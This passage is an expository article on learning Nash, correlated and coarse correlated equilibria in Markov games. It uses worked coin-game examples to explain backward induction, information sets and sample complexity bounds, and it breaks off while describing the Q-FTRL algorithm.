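# Learning equilibria in Markov games with visible states, and why the guarantees fail when players see only information sets

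## What is a Markov game, and what does it mean to learn an equilibrium of one?

A Markov game, or stochastic game, is a mathematical model of several players who act repeatedly in a shared situation that their actions change. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. A Markov game with only one player is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which studies how an agent can learn to act well from the rewards its actions bring. If the game has only one step and one situation, it is an ordinary matrix game such as rock-paper-scissors. Go is also a Markov game, with the board as the situation and one reward at the end.

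Since the late 2010s, researchers have studied how much play a learner needs to find an equilibrium of such a game when she doesn't know the rules at the outset. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only her own. Theorems show that the amount of play needed grows only polynomially with the size of the game if every player can see the current situation. These theorems give no guarantee for games like poker, where each player sees only her own cards and the betting.

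### One episode of a small game

Two players each have a coin, and a card that both can read shows the current stake, either low (1/2) or high (1). At each of three steps, they show heads or tails at the same time. If the coins match, the min-player pays the stake to the max-player; otherwise, neither pays. The first stake is always low. Each later stake is high with probability 3/4 if the coins matched in the previous step and 1/4 if they differed.

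In one possible episode, the stake starts low, both players show heads, and the max-player collects 1/2. The next stake is high, but the max-player shows heads and the min-player shows tails, so nobody pays. The stake then randomly returns to low. At the third step both players show tails, the max-player collects another 1/2, and the episode ends with a total of 1.

The stake is the *state* of this game. In the notation of *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bai and Jin, 2020), a game of this type has $S$ states, $A$ actions for the max-player, $B$ actions for the min-player and a *horizon* $H$, the number of steps in an episode. The transition rule $P_h(s' \mid s,a,b)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the players choose $a$ and $b$ in state $s$ at step $h$. The reward $r_h(s,a,b)$ lies between 0 and 1, so the total reward in an episode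 is at most $H$. The transition rule and the reward may both change from step to step. In the coin game, $S=A=B=2$ and $H=3$. Some papers instead use an endless game in which later rewards count for less, and an "effective horizon" replaces $H$.

A game is called "Markov" when its transition rule depends only on the current state, the step and the joint action, not on earlier states or actions. In the coin game, 32 different histories of stakes and coins lead to a high stake at step 3, and the rest of the game is the same after every one of them.

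The coin game is *zero-sum*, because whatever one player wins the other loses. In a *general-sum* game with $m$ players, each player $i$ has her own reward function and her own $A_i$ actions, and the rewards can be related in any way, from pure conflict to a shared goal. The number of joint actions is the product $A_1 \times \dots \times A_m$, which grows exponentially with the number of players. *Turn-based* games such as Go also fit the definition, which Bai and Jin show by giving the waiting player a single dummy action.

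### Policies and equilibria

A *policy* is a rule for choosing a player's actions, usually with some randomness. The most general kind is *history-dependent* and may use everything the player has seen in the episode. A *Markov policy* uses only the current state and the step. In the coin game, a Markov policy consists of at most six numbers, one probability of heads for each stake at each step. A history-dependent policy needs a probability for every history. The distinction matters in practice because some learning algorithms for Markov games return only history-dependent policies.

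Write $V_i^{\pi}$ for the total reward that player $i$ can expect when everyone follows the joint policy $\pi$. Write $V_i^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}$ for the most she could expect if the others kept to their part of $\pi$ and she switched to her *best response*. The difference between the two is her gain from deviating. A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint policy in which the players randomise independently of one another and nobody has anything to gain. It is an *$\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium* if, as Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, put it in symbols,

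$$\max_i \left( V_i^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}} - V_i^{\pi} \right) \le \varepsilon .$$

If both players in the coin game toss their coins fairly at every step, the coins match half the time. The expected payment is 1/4 at the first step and 3/8 at each of the other two, where the stake is high half the time, so the expected total is 1. Any choice matches a fair coin with probability 1/2, so neither player can change this total alone, and the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

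Now suppose both players show heads with probability 0.6 in every state. The expected total is about 1.05. The max-player could raise it to 1.23 by always showing heads, and the min-player could lower it to 0.78 by always showing tails. Their gains from deviating are about 0.18 and 0.27, so the pair is a 0.27-Nash equilibrium under the definition above. Papers on two-player zero-sum games often add the two gains instead, as Bai and Jin do, which gives a gap of 0.45 here. The sum is at most twice the larger gain, so the choice of measure doesn't affect bounds that ignore constants, but it does matter when comparing numerical values.

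In general-sum games, the Nash equilibrium is a poor target for an algorithm because computing one is PPAD-complete even in a one-step matrix game. Computer scientists regard this as strong evidence that no efficient method exists. Researchers therefore turn to two weaker notions, which let the players share a source of randomness. It is as if a mediator drew a joint plan and told each player only her own part. A traffic light does this when it shows one driver green and the other red, and each driver does best to obey as long as the other does.

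In a *correlated equilibrium*, no player gains by deviating from her recommendation after hearing it. In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a player must decide whether to ignore the mediator before hearing anything, and no independent policy does better than following the recommendations. For example, suppose the mediator in rock-paper-scissors picks one of the three throws at random and recommends it to both players, so that every round is a tie. A player who opts out in advance faces an opponent who throws rock, paper and scissors equally often, so she gains nothing on average. The recommendations therefore form a coarse correlated equilibrium, but not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who hears "rock" knows that her opponent heard it too and wins by throwing paper.

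An $\varepsilon$-coarse correlated equilibrium satisfies the same inequality as above, but the players' randomness need not be independent. For the $\varepsilon$-correlated equilibrium, Jin and colleagues replace the best response with the best *strategy modification*, a rule that takes the history so far and the recommended action and returns a possibly different action. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

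### What "perfect information" means here

Papers on learning in Markov games often say that the players have perfect information. Game theorists usually use that phrase more strictly, to mean that a player who is about to move knows every move made so far. Simultaneous moves break this condition. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the standard way to draw them as a tree, in which the players move in an arbitrary order and the second player cannot tell which move the first has made. In the coin game, the min-player would choose without knowing whether the other coin shows heads or tails. Game theorists would usually say she has imperfect information, even though the only thing hidden from her is a choice made at the same time.

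The learning literature uses "perfect information" for a weaker condition. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes Markov games as the fully observed case, in which an agent has perfect information about the state and the executed action. From here on, the phrase means only that every player sees the state before she acts and the joint action afterwards. Turn-based games with visible states have equilibria in deterministic policies, as Bai and Jin note, but the weaker condition also allows simultaneous moves, and simultaneous games need not have such equilibria. In the coin game, for example, an opponent can easily beat a player who never randomises.

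### Infosets, recall and trees

If the card on the table is turned so that only the max-player can read it, the min-player still sees both coins after each step but does not learn what she owes until the episode is over. At step 2 there are eight possible histories, because each of the four pairs of coins can be followed by a low or a high stake. The min-player can tell the pairs of coins apart but not the stakes, so for her the eight histories fall into four groups of two. Each group is an *information set*, or *infoset*, a set of situations that a player cannot tell apart and in which she must therefore act the same way. At step 3 she has 16 infosets of four histories each. Including the single infoset at the start, her total is $Y = 1 + 4 + 16 = 21$. If the max-player remembers everything, she can distinguish all the histories, so her total is $X = 1 + 8 + 64 = 73$.

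These numbers require *perfect recall*, which means that a player never forgets what she observed or did, so only one sequence of her own earlier infosets and actions can lead to each of her infosets. A min-player who remembered only the latest pair of coins would not have perfect recall. Garrido-Merchán points out that in machine learning this is a property of the architecture, not of the task, since a neural network that receives only the current observation has imperfect recall in any game where the past matters.

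The corresponding property of the game itself is *tree structure*, which means that each state can be reached by exactly one history of states and actions. The coin game does not have this property, because 32 histories lead to a high stake at step 3. Defining the state as the whole history would give the game a tree structure, but would increase the number of states from two to 73. With ten steps, the last step alone would have $8^9$, or about 134 million, states.

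Game theorists nevertheless start from the *extensive-form game*. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this is a tree of possible choices, with no world state that evolves over time. Each node stands for one sequence of actions, and infosets group the nodes that a player cannot distinguish. A *partially observable Markov game* keeps the evolving state but hides it from the players, each of whom receives only her own observations. We can classify all of these models with two yes-or-no questions.

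| | No tree: many histories can lead to the same state | Tree: one history for each state |
|---|---|---|
| **State visible to all** | Markov games | Extensive-form games in which only simultaneous choices are hidden |
| **State hidden** | Partially observable Markov games | Imperfect-information extensive-form games, such as poker |

The right-hand column is a special case of the left, and the upper row is a special case of the lower one, since a visible state is an observation that reveals everything. Partially observable Markov games therefore include all the others, and much of the learning literature defines the lower right cell as a special case of them. Kozuno, Munos and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, start from a partially observable Markov game and assume tree structure and perfect recall. *Best of Both Worlds*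 (2025) calls the resulting game a "tree-structured perfect-recall partially-observable Markov game".

This covers almost every extensive-form game with perfect recall. It leaves out games that are not *timeable*, meaning that one cannot sort the infosets of all players into successive time steps. Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, argue that any game played against people in the real world must be timeable. They also prove that the two lower cells correspond. "Unrolling" a partially observable game into its histories yields an extensive-form game, and every timeable extensive-form game with perfect recall arises this way from some partially observable game.

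This makes the two cells nearly equal in what their models can express. It helps less with learning, because unrolling can make the game far larger. Liu, Szepesvári and Jin (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games*, give an example with one player, two states, two actions and two observations. Any equivalent extensive-form game with perfect recall needs on the order of $4^{H-1}$ infosets, which is more than 260,000 for $H = 10$ steps.

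### What it means to learn

So far the rules were known, so finding an equilibrium required only computation. In the learning problem, the transition rule and the rewards are unknown, and the learner has to infer what she needs from samples. She usually gets *bandit feedback*, which means she sees what happened in the episodes she played but not what would have happened if she had acted differently. In a Markov game, she can see which state she is in. But in the setting of Kozuno and colleagues, the players don't know the set of states or the shape of the tree, and each sees only her own infosets, actions and rewards.

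Most of the results concern *self-play*, in which one learning procedure controls all the players, has them play against each other and then returns a joint policy. The procedure's *sample complexity* is the amount of data that suffices to make this policy an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium with high probability. A related measure is *regret*, the total shortfall of the policies played during learning against a benchmark, usually the best fixed policy in hindsight. Bai and Jin use a more demanding benchmark, comparing each episode's policies with the best responses to them.

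Sample complexity comes in two units. A *sample* is one step, that is, one observed transition from a state and joint action to a next state. An *episode* consists of $H$ steps, so a bound in episodes becomes a bound in samples when one multiplies it by $H$. Li, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*, state earlier results both ways. One algorithm for two-player zero-sum games needs

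$$\widetilde{O}\!\left(\frac{H^3SAB}{\varepsilon^2}\right) \text{ episodes, or } \widetilde{O}\!\left(\frac{H^4SAB}{\varepsilon^2}\right) \text{ samples,}$$

where $\widetilde{O}$ means that the formula omits constants and logarithmic factors. For the coin game with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the expressions come to 21,600 episodes and 64,800 samples. Because of the omitted factors these are not predictions, but they show how the bound scales: halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples both. A reader who overlooks the units will think one algorithm better than another by a factor of $H$ when the two are equal.

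The letter $S$ is also easy to misread. Papers on Markov games use it for the number of states that can occur at a single step, while papers on extensive-form games use it for the total number of states over all steps. The latter also count the infosets, $X$ and $Y$, over all steps.

How hard the problem is depends on how the learner may collect her samples, and the literature distinguishes three kinds of access.

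- With a *simulator*, also called a generative model, she names any state, joint action and step, and receives a next state drawn from the true transition rule.
- Under a *reachability assumption* she has to play the game from its start, but the game is such that play can get to every relevant state; *A Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Unknown Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2021) contrasts a mild version, in which some policy of the agent leads from any state to any other in finite expected time whatever stationary policy the opponent follows, with a much stronger one, in which every pair of stationary policies does.
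- In the *exploration* setting she has neither help, and must find her own way to states that careless play would almost never visit.

### Two bodies of results that do not transfer

Imperfect-information extensive-form games (IIEFGs) have their own learning theory, which measures the size of a game by its information sets (infosets). In *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, Bai, Jin and colleagues (2023) gave the first algorithms whose sample complexity grows only linearly with the number of infosets. The paper also reviews results on learning Markov games. These cover two-player zero-sum games, both under simulator or reachability assumptions and in the exploration setting, as well as correlated and coarse correlated equilibria in games with many players. The paper concludes that "these results do not imply results for learning IIEFGs", because the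 Markov games in those works do not allow imperfect information.

The theorems require a visible state, so they don't apply to any of the games in the lower row of the table. They don't require a tree, so they also cover the games in the upper right cell. The paragraph's title could mislead a reader because it names the missing tree as if that were the obstacle.

Results do not transfer in the opposite direction either. Jin and colleagues observe that extensive-form games are special cases of Markov games, in which each state can be reached from only one state at the step before, so theorems about them do not directly yield theorems about Markov games in general. When players see only infosets, the larger class must be partially observable Markov games, and Liu and colleagues make the corresponding point about those. *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games* (2022)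 adds that the work on Markov games does not assume perfect recall, and finds "no direct comparison between the two" settings.

This reasoning is valid, since a theorem about one class of games guarantees nothing about games outside it, but the methods themselves might still work there. An algorithm might use the visible state only for convenience, in which case a modest change would adapt it to infosets, or it might depend on the state at every step. We can't tell which from one sentence in a review of related work, so we need to look at how the algorithms use the state. Nearly all of them build on the same procedure, which computes an equilibrium one state at a time, working backwards from the last step.

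## Why does a visible state let an equilibrium be computed one state at a time?

The procedure comes from Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953). Suppose for now that the players know the rules. At the last step of an episode, each state is an ordinary matrix game, because nothing follows it. Von Neumann's minimax theorem gives every zero-sum matrix game a *value*, an amount that the max-player can secure on average whatever her opponent does and that the min-player can stop her from exceeding. One step earlier, the players also care about the next state. We have already computed the value of each possible next state, so we can add the expected value to the immediate reward. This gives another matrix game, called the *stage game* of the current state, and its value is the value of that state.

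In the form that Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, use, the recursion starts from $V_{H+1}^\star = 0$ and runs backwards:

$$Q_h^\star(s,a,b) = r_h(s,a,b) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V_{h+1}^\star(s'),$$

$$V_h^\star(s) = \max_{\mu}\min_{\nu}\sum_{a,b}\mu(a)\,\nu(b)\,Q_h^\star(s,a,b).$$

The first line computes the payoffs of the stage game, and the second solves the game. Here $\mu$ and $\nu$ are only the action probabilities at one state and step, so each game is small and can be solved efficiently by linear programming.

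### A two-step example

Two players show heads or tails in a first state that pays nothing. If the coins match, they move to state $U$; if the coins differ, they move to state $W$. There they show coins once more, and the min-player pays the max-player according to these matrices, with the max-player's coin in the rows and heads first:

$$U = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1/2\end{pmatrix}.$$

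In $U$ both players show heads with probability 1/2, and the value is 1/2. In $W$, suppose the max-player shows heads with probability $p$. Her expected payoff is $p$ if her opponent shows heads and $(1-p)/2$ if her opponent shows tails. The min-player will choose whichever is smaller, so the max-player does best to make them equal. That gives $p = 1/3$ and a value of 1/3. By the same calculation, the min-player also shows heads with probability 1/3.

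The first state pays nothing, so its stage game contains only the two values just found:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1/2 & 1/3\\ 1/3 & 1/2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both players toss fairly again, and the value of the whole game is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13 = 5/12$.

The recursion solved three two-by-two matrix games. Writing the whole game as a single matrix would instead require a row or column for every deterministic plan. A plan specifies a coin for the first step and one for each of the four pairs that may come up there, so each player has $2^5 = 32$ plans. The recursion is smaller because it solves $U$ once, although two heads and two tails both lead there. The gap widens quickly in longer games. The three-step coin game of the previous section has 73 histories and therefore $2^{73}$ plans for each player, nearly $10^{22}$, but only five stage games.

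### What the visible state contributes

*A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) gives a short proof that the recursion is correct. The max-player can secure the value of the current stage game by playing her optimal strategy for it and then playing optimally in the game that remains. The min-player can do the same, so neither can guarantee a better result. In the example, a fair first toss leads to $U$ half the time whatever the min-player shows, and the max-player then secures 1/2 in $U$ or 1/3 in $W$.

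The proof uses the state in two ways. First, once the players are in $U$, the coins that brought them there affect neither future payoffs nor the available choices, so the remaining game is the same after either history. Second, both players can see that they are in $U$, so each can play the strategy for that state. Sorin, in *Classification and Basic Tools*, attributes the recursive structure to the current state being public knowledge, and notes that the usual recursion is no longer available when some player lacks this knowledge.

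The same reasoning makes it easy to test a policy. If the max-player commits to a Markov policy $\mu$, her randomness becomes part of the environment. The min-player then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, with rewards $\sum_a \mu_h(a\mid s)\,r_h(s,a,b)$ and transition probabilities $\sum_a \mu_h(a\mid s)\,P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)$. Backward induction solves it, taking a minimum over the min-player's actions instead of a minimax. If the max-player tosses a fair coin in every state, the min-player's best response in $W$ is tails. The expected reward there is then 1/4, and the max-player's expected total falls from 5/12 to 3/8.

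Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, point out that this Markov best response is as good as any history-dependent one, but that the best response to a history-dependent policy need not be Markov. For example, if the max-player always repeats her first coin in $U$, the min-player can keep her payoff there at zero by showing the opposite. To do so, the min-player must show tails after two heads and heads after two tails, which is impossible with a rule based only on the state.

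### Why small errors stay small

A learner doesn't know the rewards and transition probabilities, so she fills in the stage games with estimates. Let $\widehat V_{h+1}$ be the values she has computed for the next step. Suppose every entry she fills in at step $h$ is within $\delta$ of $r_h + P_h\widehat V_{h+1}$, the entry she would get from the true rewards and transition probabilities and the same next-step values.

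Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, states the inequality on which Shapley's analysis rests:

$$\left|\operatorname{val}(B)-\operatorname{val}(C)\right| \le \max_{i,j}\left|b_{ij}-c_{ij}\right| .$$

Changing the entries of a matrix game by at most $\delta$ changes its value by at most $\delta$, because an optimal strategy for one matrix secures at most $\delta$ less in the other. At the last step, each computed value is therefore off by at most $\delta$. One step earlier, each entry has its own error of at most $\delta$ plus an average of the errors in the next values. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the total is at most $2\delta$. After $H$ steps, the error is at most $H\delta$. The bound grows only linearly because no step magnifies the errors it inherits. If each step doubled them, the bound would grow like $2^H$ and be too large to be useful for long games.

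The policies are sound too, which matters more than the accuracy of the computed value. Let $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\nu$ be the policies she gets by solving the estimated stage games. By the same induction, $\hat\mu$ secures at least $\widehat V_1 - H\delta$ in the true game, and $\hat\nu$ concedes at most $\widehat V_1 + H\delta$. Hence

$$V_1^{\dagger,\hat\nu}-V_1^{\hat\mu,\dagger} \le 2H\delta ,$$

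and neither player can gain more than $2H\delta$ by deviating. An accuracy of $\delta = \varepsilon/(2H)$ is enough for an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. The learner needs that accuracy for at most $HSAB$ entries, each of which is an average that she can estimate from observed rewards and next states. The number of histories does not enter.

The bound is often loose. Suppose the learner in the two-step game thinks the payoff for two tails in $W$ is 0.6 instead of 0.5 and gets everything else right. She computes a value of 0.375 for $W$ and 0.4375 for the game, whose true value is about 0.417. In the true game, her policy for the max-player guarantees 0.406 and her policy for the min-player concedes 0.4375. The formula with $\delta = 0.1$ and $H = 2$ allows a gap of 0.4, but the actual gap is only about 0.03 because one entry is wrong, in a state that the players reach half the time.

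### Games without a last step

In an endless game, a reward $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ times as much, for a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. There is no last step to start from, and the value of a state appears on both sides of the equation:

$$V^\star(s) = \operatorname{val}\Big( r(s,\cdot,\cdot) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\cdot,\cdot)\,V^\star(s')\Big).$$

One can still put any guess for the values into the right-hand side, solve the stage games, and use the results as the next guess. By the inequality above, each round multiplies the distance between two guesses by at most $\gamma$. Such a map is called a *contraction*. It has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any starting guess. Shapley's original model has no discounting but gives the game a positive chance of ending at every step. Kalogiannis shows that if this chance is always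 at least $1-\gamma$, the contraction factor is again $\gamma$.

In an example from Renault, only one state is still undecided. Each player there either waits or acts. If both wait, the payoff is 0 and the game continues. If exactly one acts, the max-player receives 1 at this step and every later one. If both act, she receives nothing from then on. With discount factor $\gamma = 3/4$ and the total scaled so that receiving 1 forever is worth 1, the equation for the undecided state's value $v$ becomes $v = 1/(2-\tfrac34 v)$. Applying it repeatedly from a guess of 0 gives 0.5, 0.615, 0.65 and 0.661, approaching the true value of 2/3. In equilibrium, both players wait with probability 2/3 at every step. Their optimal policy is *stationary*, meaning that it ignores both the step and the history. With only two steps and no discounting, they would wait with probability 4/7 at the first step and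 1/2 at the second.

Errors accumulate much as before. Sorin proves in *Discounted Stochastic Games* that strategies within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in every stage game are within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of optimal overall, where $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon.

### A minimax theorem without bilinearity

In a matrix game, the expected payoff is *bilinear*, meaning linear in each player's probabilities when the other's stay fixed. Von Neumann's theorem relies on this property. In a Markov game, a player's probabilities at successive steps multiply one another, so the value of a pair of Markov policies is generally not bilinear, as both Liu and colleagues and Bai and colleagues note.

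In the two-step game, averaging two policies state by state can lower the payoff. Suppose the min-player always shows heads, and the max-player shows heads with probability $x$ at the first step, $u$ in $U$ and $w$ in $W$. Her expected payoff is $xu+(1-x)w$. She gets 1 with the policy $(x,u,w)=(1,1,0)$ and also with $(0,0,1)$, but only 1/2 if she averages the two state by state. Tossing a coin before the game to choose between them would keep the payoff at 1, but she would no longer be playing a Markov policy, because what she shows in $U$ would depend on what she showed at the first step.

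The minimax equality holds all the same:

$$\max_\mu\min_\nu V_1^{\mu,\nu} = \min_\nu\max_\mu V_1^{\mu,\nu}.$$

The recursion proves the equality one state at a time. With the next values fixed, each stage game is bilinear in the players' action probabilities at that state, so von Neumann's theorem applies. Together, the stage strategies give the max-player a policy that secures at least $V_1^\star$ and the min-player a policy that concedes at most $V_1^\star$. The left side of the equation is therefore at least $V_1^\star$ and the right side at most $V_1^\star$. Since the left side can never exceed the right, both equal $V_1^\star$.

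This stage-by-stage argument doesn't apply to algorithms that adjust entire policies. In a matrix game, two players who follow their own payoff gradients at the same speed may cycle forever, but the average of their strategies still approaches an equilibrium. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, explain that averaging may fail in Markov games because its analysis requires the payoff to be convex for one player and concave for the other, which it need not be. They prove convergence when one player learns much more slowly than the other, with step sizes on the order of $\varepsilon^{10.5}$ and $\varepsilon^6$. In games with perfect recall, describing strategies in sequence form makes the payoff bilinear, as it is in a matrix game.

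### Several players with interests of their own

Backward induction also works in general-sum games. Each player $i$ now has her own value $V_{h+1,i}$ for every next state, and a stage game has one payoff table per player. At each state, the algorithm picks an equilibrium of the stage game and records each player's expected payoff, then moves back a step. If every stage choice is a Nash equilibrium, the result is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game. The same holds for correlated and coarse correlated equilibria if the mediator makes a fresh draw at every step.

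The argument works backward from the last step, where there are no future payoffs. Suppose that no deviation from step $h+1$ onwards can give player $i$ more than $V_{h+1,i}$. Then, whatever she does at step $h$, her future payoff is at most the value already included in the stage game's payoffs. A deviation from step $h$ onwards could therefore be profitable only if it were profitable in the stage game, which is impossible because the players play an equilibrium of that game.

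The three choices require different amounts of computation. Liu and colleagues use linear programming to find correlated and coarse correlated equilibria of the stage games in polynomial time, whereas the Nash version is as hard as finding Nash equilibria in matrix games. In two-player zero-sum games, linear programming is enough even for the Nash version. The players of a zero-sum matrix game reach a Nash equilibrium if each randomises independently, using the action frequencies that a coarse correlated equilibrium gives them. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the mediator's matching recommendations give each player the uniform strategy.

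General-sum games do not have a unique value for each state. In a version of the two-step game where both players receive the amount in the matrix, $W$ has three equilibria. Both showing heads is worth 1 to each player, both showing tails is worth 1/2, and each showing heads with probability 1/3 is worth 1/3. The choice of equilibrium at the second step also affects what the players want at the first. If they will coordinate on heads in $W$ but toss fairly in $U$, they want their first coins to differ; if they will coordinate in $U$ but not in $W$, they want them to match. Always showing heads is an equilibrium of the whole game worth 1 to each player, while the policies from the zero-sum version form another worth only 5/12. Backward induction may return either one, depending on how it selects among the stage equilibria.

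A small estimation error can change which equilibrium is selected, so the computed values need not converge to any particular number. The bound on gains from deviating still holds, because it compares the true game with whatever values the learner computed and doesn't require those values to be unique. Liu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, every equilibrium of the estimated game is an approximate equilibrium of the true one, for all three equilibrium notions.

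Equilibria are harder to compute when the game never ends. Sorin shows that a finite discounted game always has a stationary Nash equilibrium, but the proof replaces the contraction with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which gives no efficient way to find the equilibrium. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) shows that even approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibria are PPAD-hard to compute with two players. The proof uses turn-based games, where only one player acts in each state, so there is nothing to correlate and coarse correlated equilibria coincide with Nash equilibria. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) extends the hardness result to games in which a single player controls all the transitions and each player has only two actions.

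The difficulty comes from requiring the same behaviour at every step. If policies may depend on the step, one can cut the game off after enough steps and apply backward induction. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted rewards after step 100 total less than 0.0003, so ignoring them barely changes what any player could gain by deviating.

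## How many samples are needed when every state can be sampled or easily reached?

Backward induction reduces learning a game to estimating its stage games. With a simulator, the learner can sample any state directly, without having to reach it through play. The remaining questions are how many samples each entry of a stage game needs and whether every entry must be sampled.

### Sampling every joint action equally often

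The simplest way to use a simulator is the *plug-in method*. The learner draws $N$ next states for every state and joint action and estimates the transition rule by counting:

$$\widehat P(s'\mid s,a,b)=\frac{\text{number of draws from }(s,a,b)\text{ that gave }s'}{N}.$$

She then solves the estimated game as if it were the real one. Zhang, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, analysed this method for endless two-player zero-sum games with discount factor $\gamma$. They take the rewards as known, since estimating them would add little to the cost. To find the value of the game to within $\varepsilon$, the learner needs

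$$\widetilde O\!\left(\frac{SAB}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\right)\text{ samples}$$

in total. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this comes to 100,000 draws per entry before constants and logarithms.

A direct argument gives a bound with the fourth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead of the third. The value of a state is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so an average over $N$ sampled next states is typically off by up to $1/((1-\gamma)\sqrt N)$. Errors accumulate over the effective horizon, which multiplies them by another $1/(1-\gamma)$. To bring the accumulated error below $\varepsilon$, the learner would need about $1/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ draws per entry.

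That estimate is too pessimistic, because the next state cannot make a large difference to the total reward at every step. The total lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so its variance is at most about $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. This variance is a discounted sum of contributions from effectively $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so a typical step contributes only about $1/(1-\gamma)$. The error in a typical entry is then about $1/\sqrt{(1-\gamma)N}$, and the accumulated error is about $1/\sqrt{(1-\gamma)^3N}$. For a fixed accuracy, $N$ therefore grows with the third power of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

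A full proof must also account for dependent errors, because the estimated values and the estimated transition rule come from the same draws. Zhang and colleagues compare the estimated game with auxiliary games in which one state always leads back to itself. The values in such a game do not depend on the draws taken at that state, and they are close enough to the estimated values for the proof to work.

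Good policies are harder to obtain than a good estimate of the value. When two actions in a state are almost equally good, a tiny change in the estimates can move the optimal strategy entirely from one to the other. If the learner may use any method to solve the estimated game, Zhang and colleagues can only show that a number of samples proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$ is enough. For $\gamma=0.9$, this factor is 100 times as large as $(1-\gamma)^{-3}$. They recover the third power when the solver is *smooth*, meaning that a small change in the equilibrium values changes the policies by at most a constant multiple of it. Adding a small reward for randomness to each stage game makes the solver smooth, because the modified game has exactly one solution, which changes gradually with the payoffs.

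### What equal sampling cannot save

The learner doesn't need to know the rewards while she is collecting samples for the plug-in method. She can estimate the transition rule once and fill in the rewards later, and she can reuse the same data for $M$ different reward functions at an extra cost of only about $\log M$. Zhang and colleagues call this the *reward-agnostic* case and prove that any method that samples in this way needs on the order of $SAB/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples. The plug-in method is therefore optimal there, up to logarithms. If the learner may use the rewards to decide what to sample, their lower bound is only

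$$\widetilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{S(A+B)}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

If each player has 100 actions, $AB$ is 10,000 and $A+B$ is 200, so $AB$ is 50 times larger. When one player has only one action, the two lower bounds agree up to constants, which may be why nobody had distinguished the two cases in single-agent learning.

The first lower bound, which is for reward-agnostic learners, also applies to a learner who samples every joint action equally often. Her sampling does not depend on the rewards, even if she knows them, so she cannot beat the bound however she analyses the data afterwards.

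Suppose a game has one decision and 100 actions per player, and in equilibrium the min-player always plays action 37. To check that the max-player cannot gain by deviating, the learner needs accurate estimates of the max-player's 100 actions against action 37. Sampling all action pairs equally puts only one draw in a hundred on these pairs and the rest on pairs that matter much less. More generally, one can verify that two policies form an equilibrium from $A+B$ payoffs, one for each player's action against the opponent's policy. The learner does not know the equilibrium policies in advance, but it can direct more of its samples towards them as it learns.

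### When players take turns

The product $AB$ never arises if only one player acts in each state, since each state then has one entry for each of that player's actions. For such games, Sidford, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Discounted Stochastic Two-Player Games with Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexity*, found an algorithm that uses

$$\widetilde O\!\left(\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\right)\text{ samples,}$$

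where $A$ is the number of actions in each state. Solving an ordinary Markov decision process already takes this many samples, up to logarithms. Adding an opponent who takes turns therefore costs almost nothing in data.

Their algorithm adapts a fast form of Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. The single-agent version relies on estimates that approach the true value from one side. If an estimate never exceeds the value the current policy achieves, an estimate close to the optimum guarantees that the policy is good. A game requires estimates that approach from below for the max-player and from above for the min-player, and Sidford and colleagues show how to keep both stable. The algorithm's policies are deterministic, and its running time is proportional to the number of samples.

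The comparison changes when the rules are known and the solution must be exact. Linear programming solves Markov decision processes in polynomial time, but when Sidford and colleagues wrote in 2019, nobody knew whether turn-based games could also be solved in polynomial time if the discount factor is part of the input. An algorithm that only has to be accurate to within $\varepsilon$ avoids this difficulty.

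### Letting the players choose the samples

With simultaneous moves, the learner can replace $AB$ with $A+B$ in the sample count by using each player's current policy to choose the other player's samples. The *Q-FTRL* algorithm of Li and colleagues does this for games with $H$ steps. FTRL stands for "follow the regularised leader", a general method for repeated decisions. In each round, the player favours the actions that have done best so far, but a penalty keeps her from concentrating on them too quickly.

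Q-FTRL works backwards from the last step. When it comes to step $h$, it has already fixed its estimates $\widehat V_{h+1}$ of the values at the next step. It then runs $K$ rounds, starting from uniform policies. In round $k$ it does the following for the max-player:

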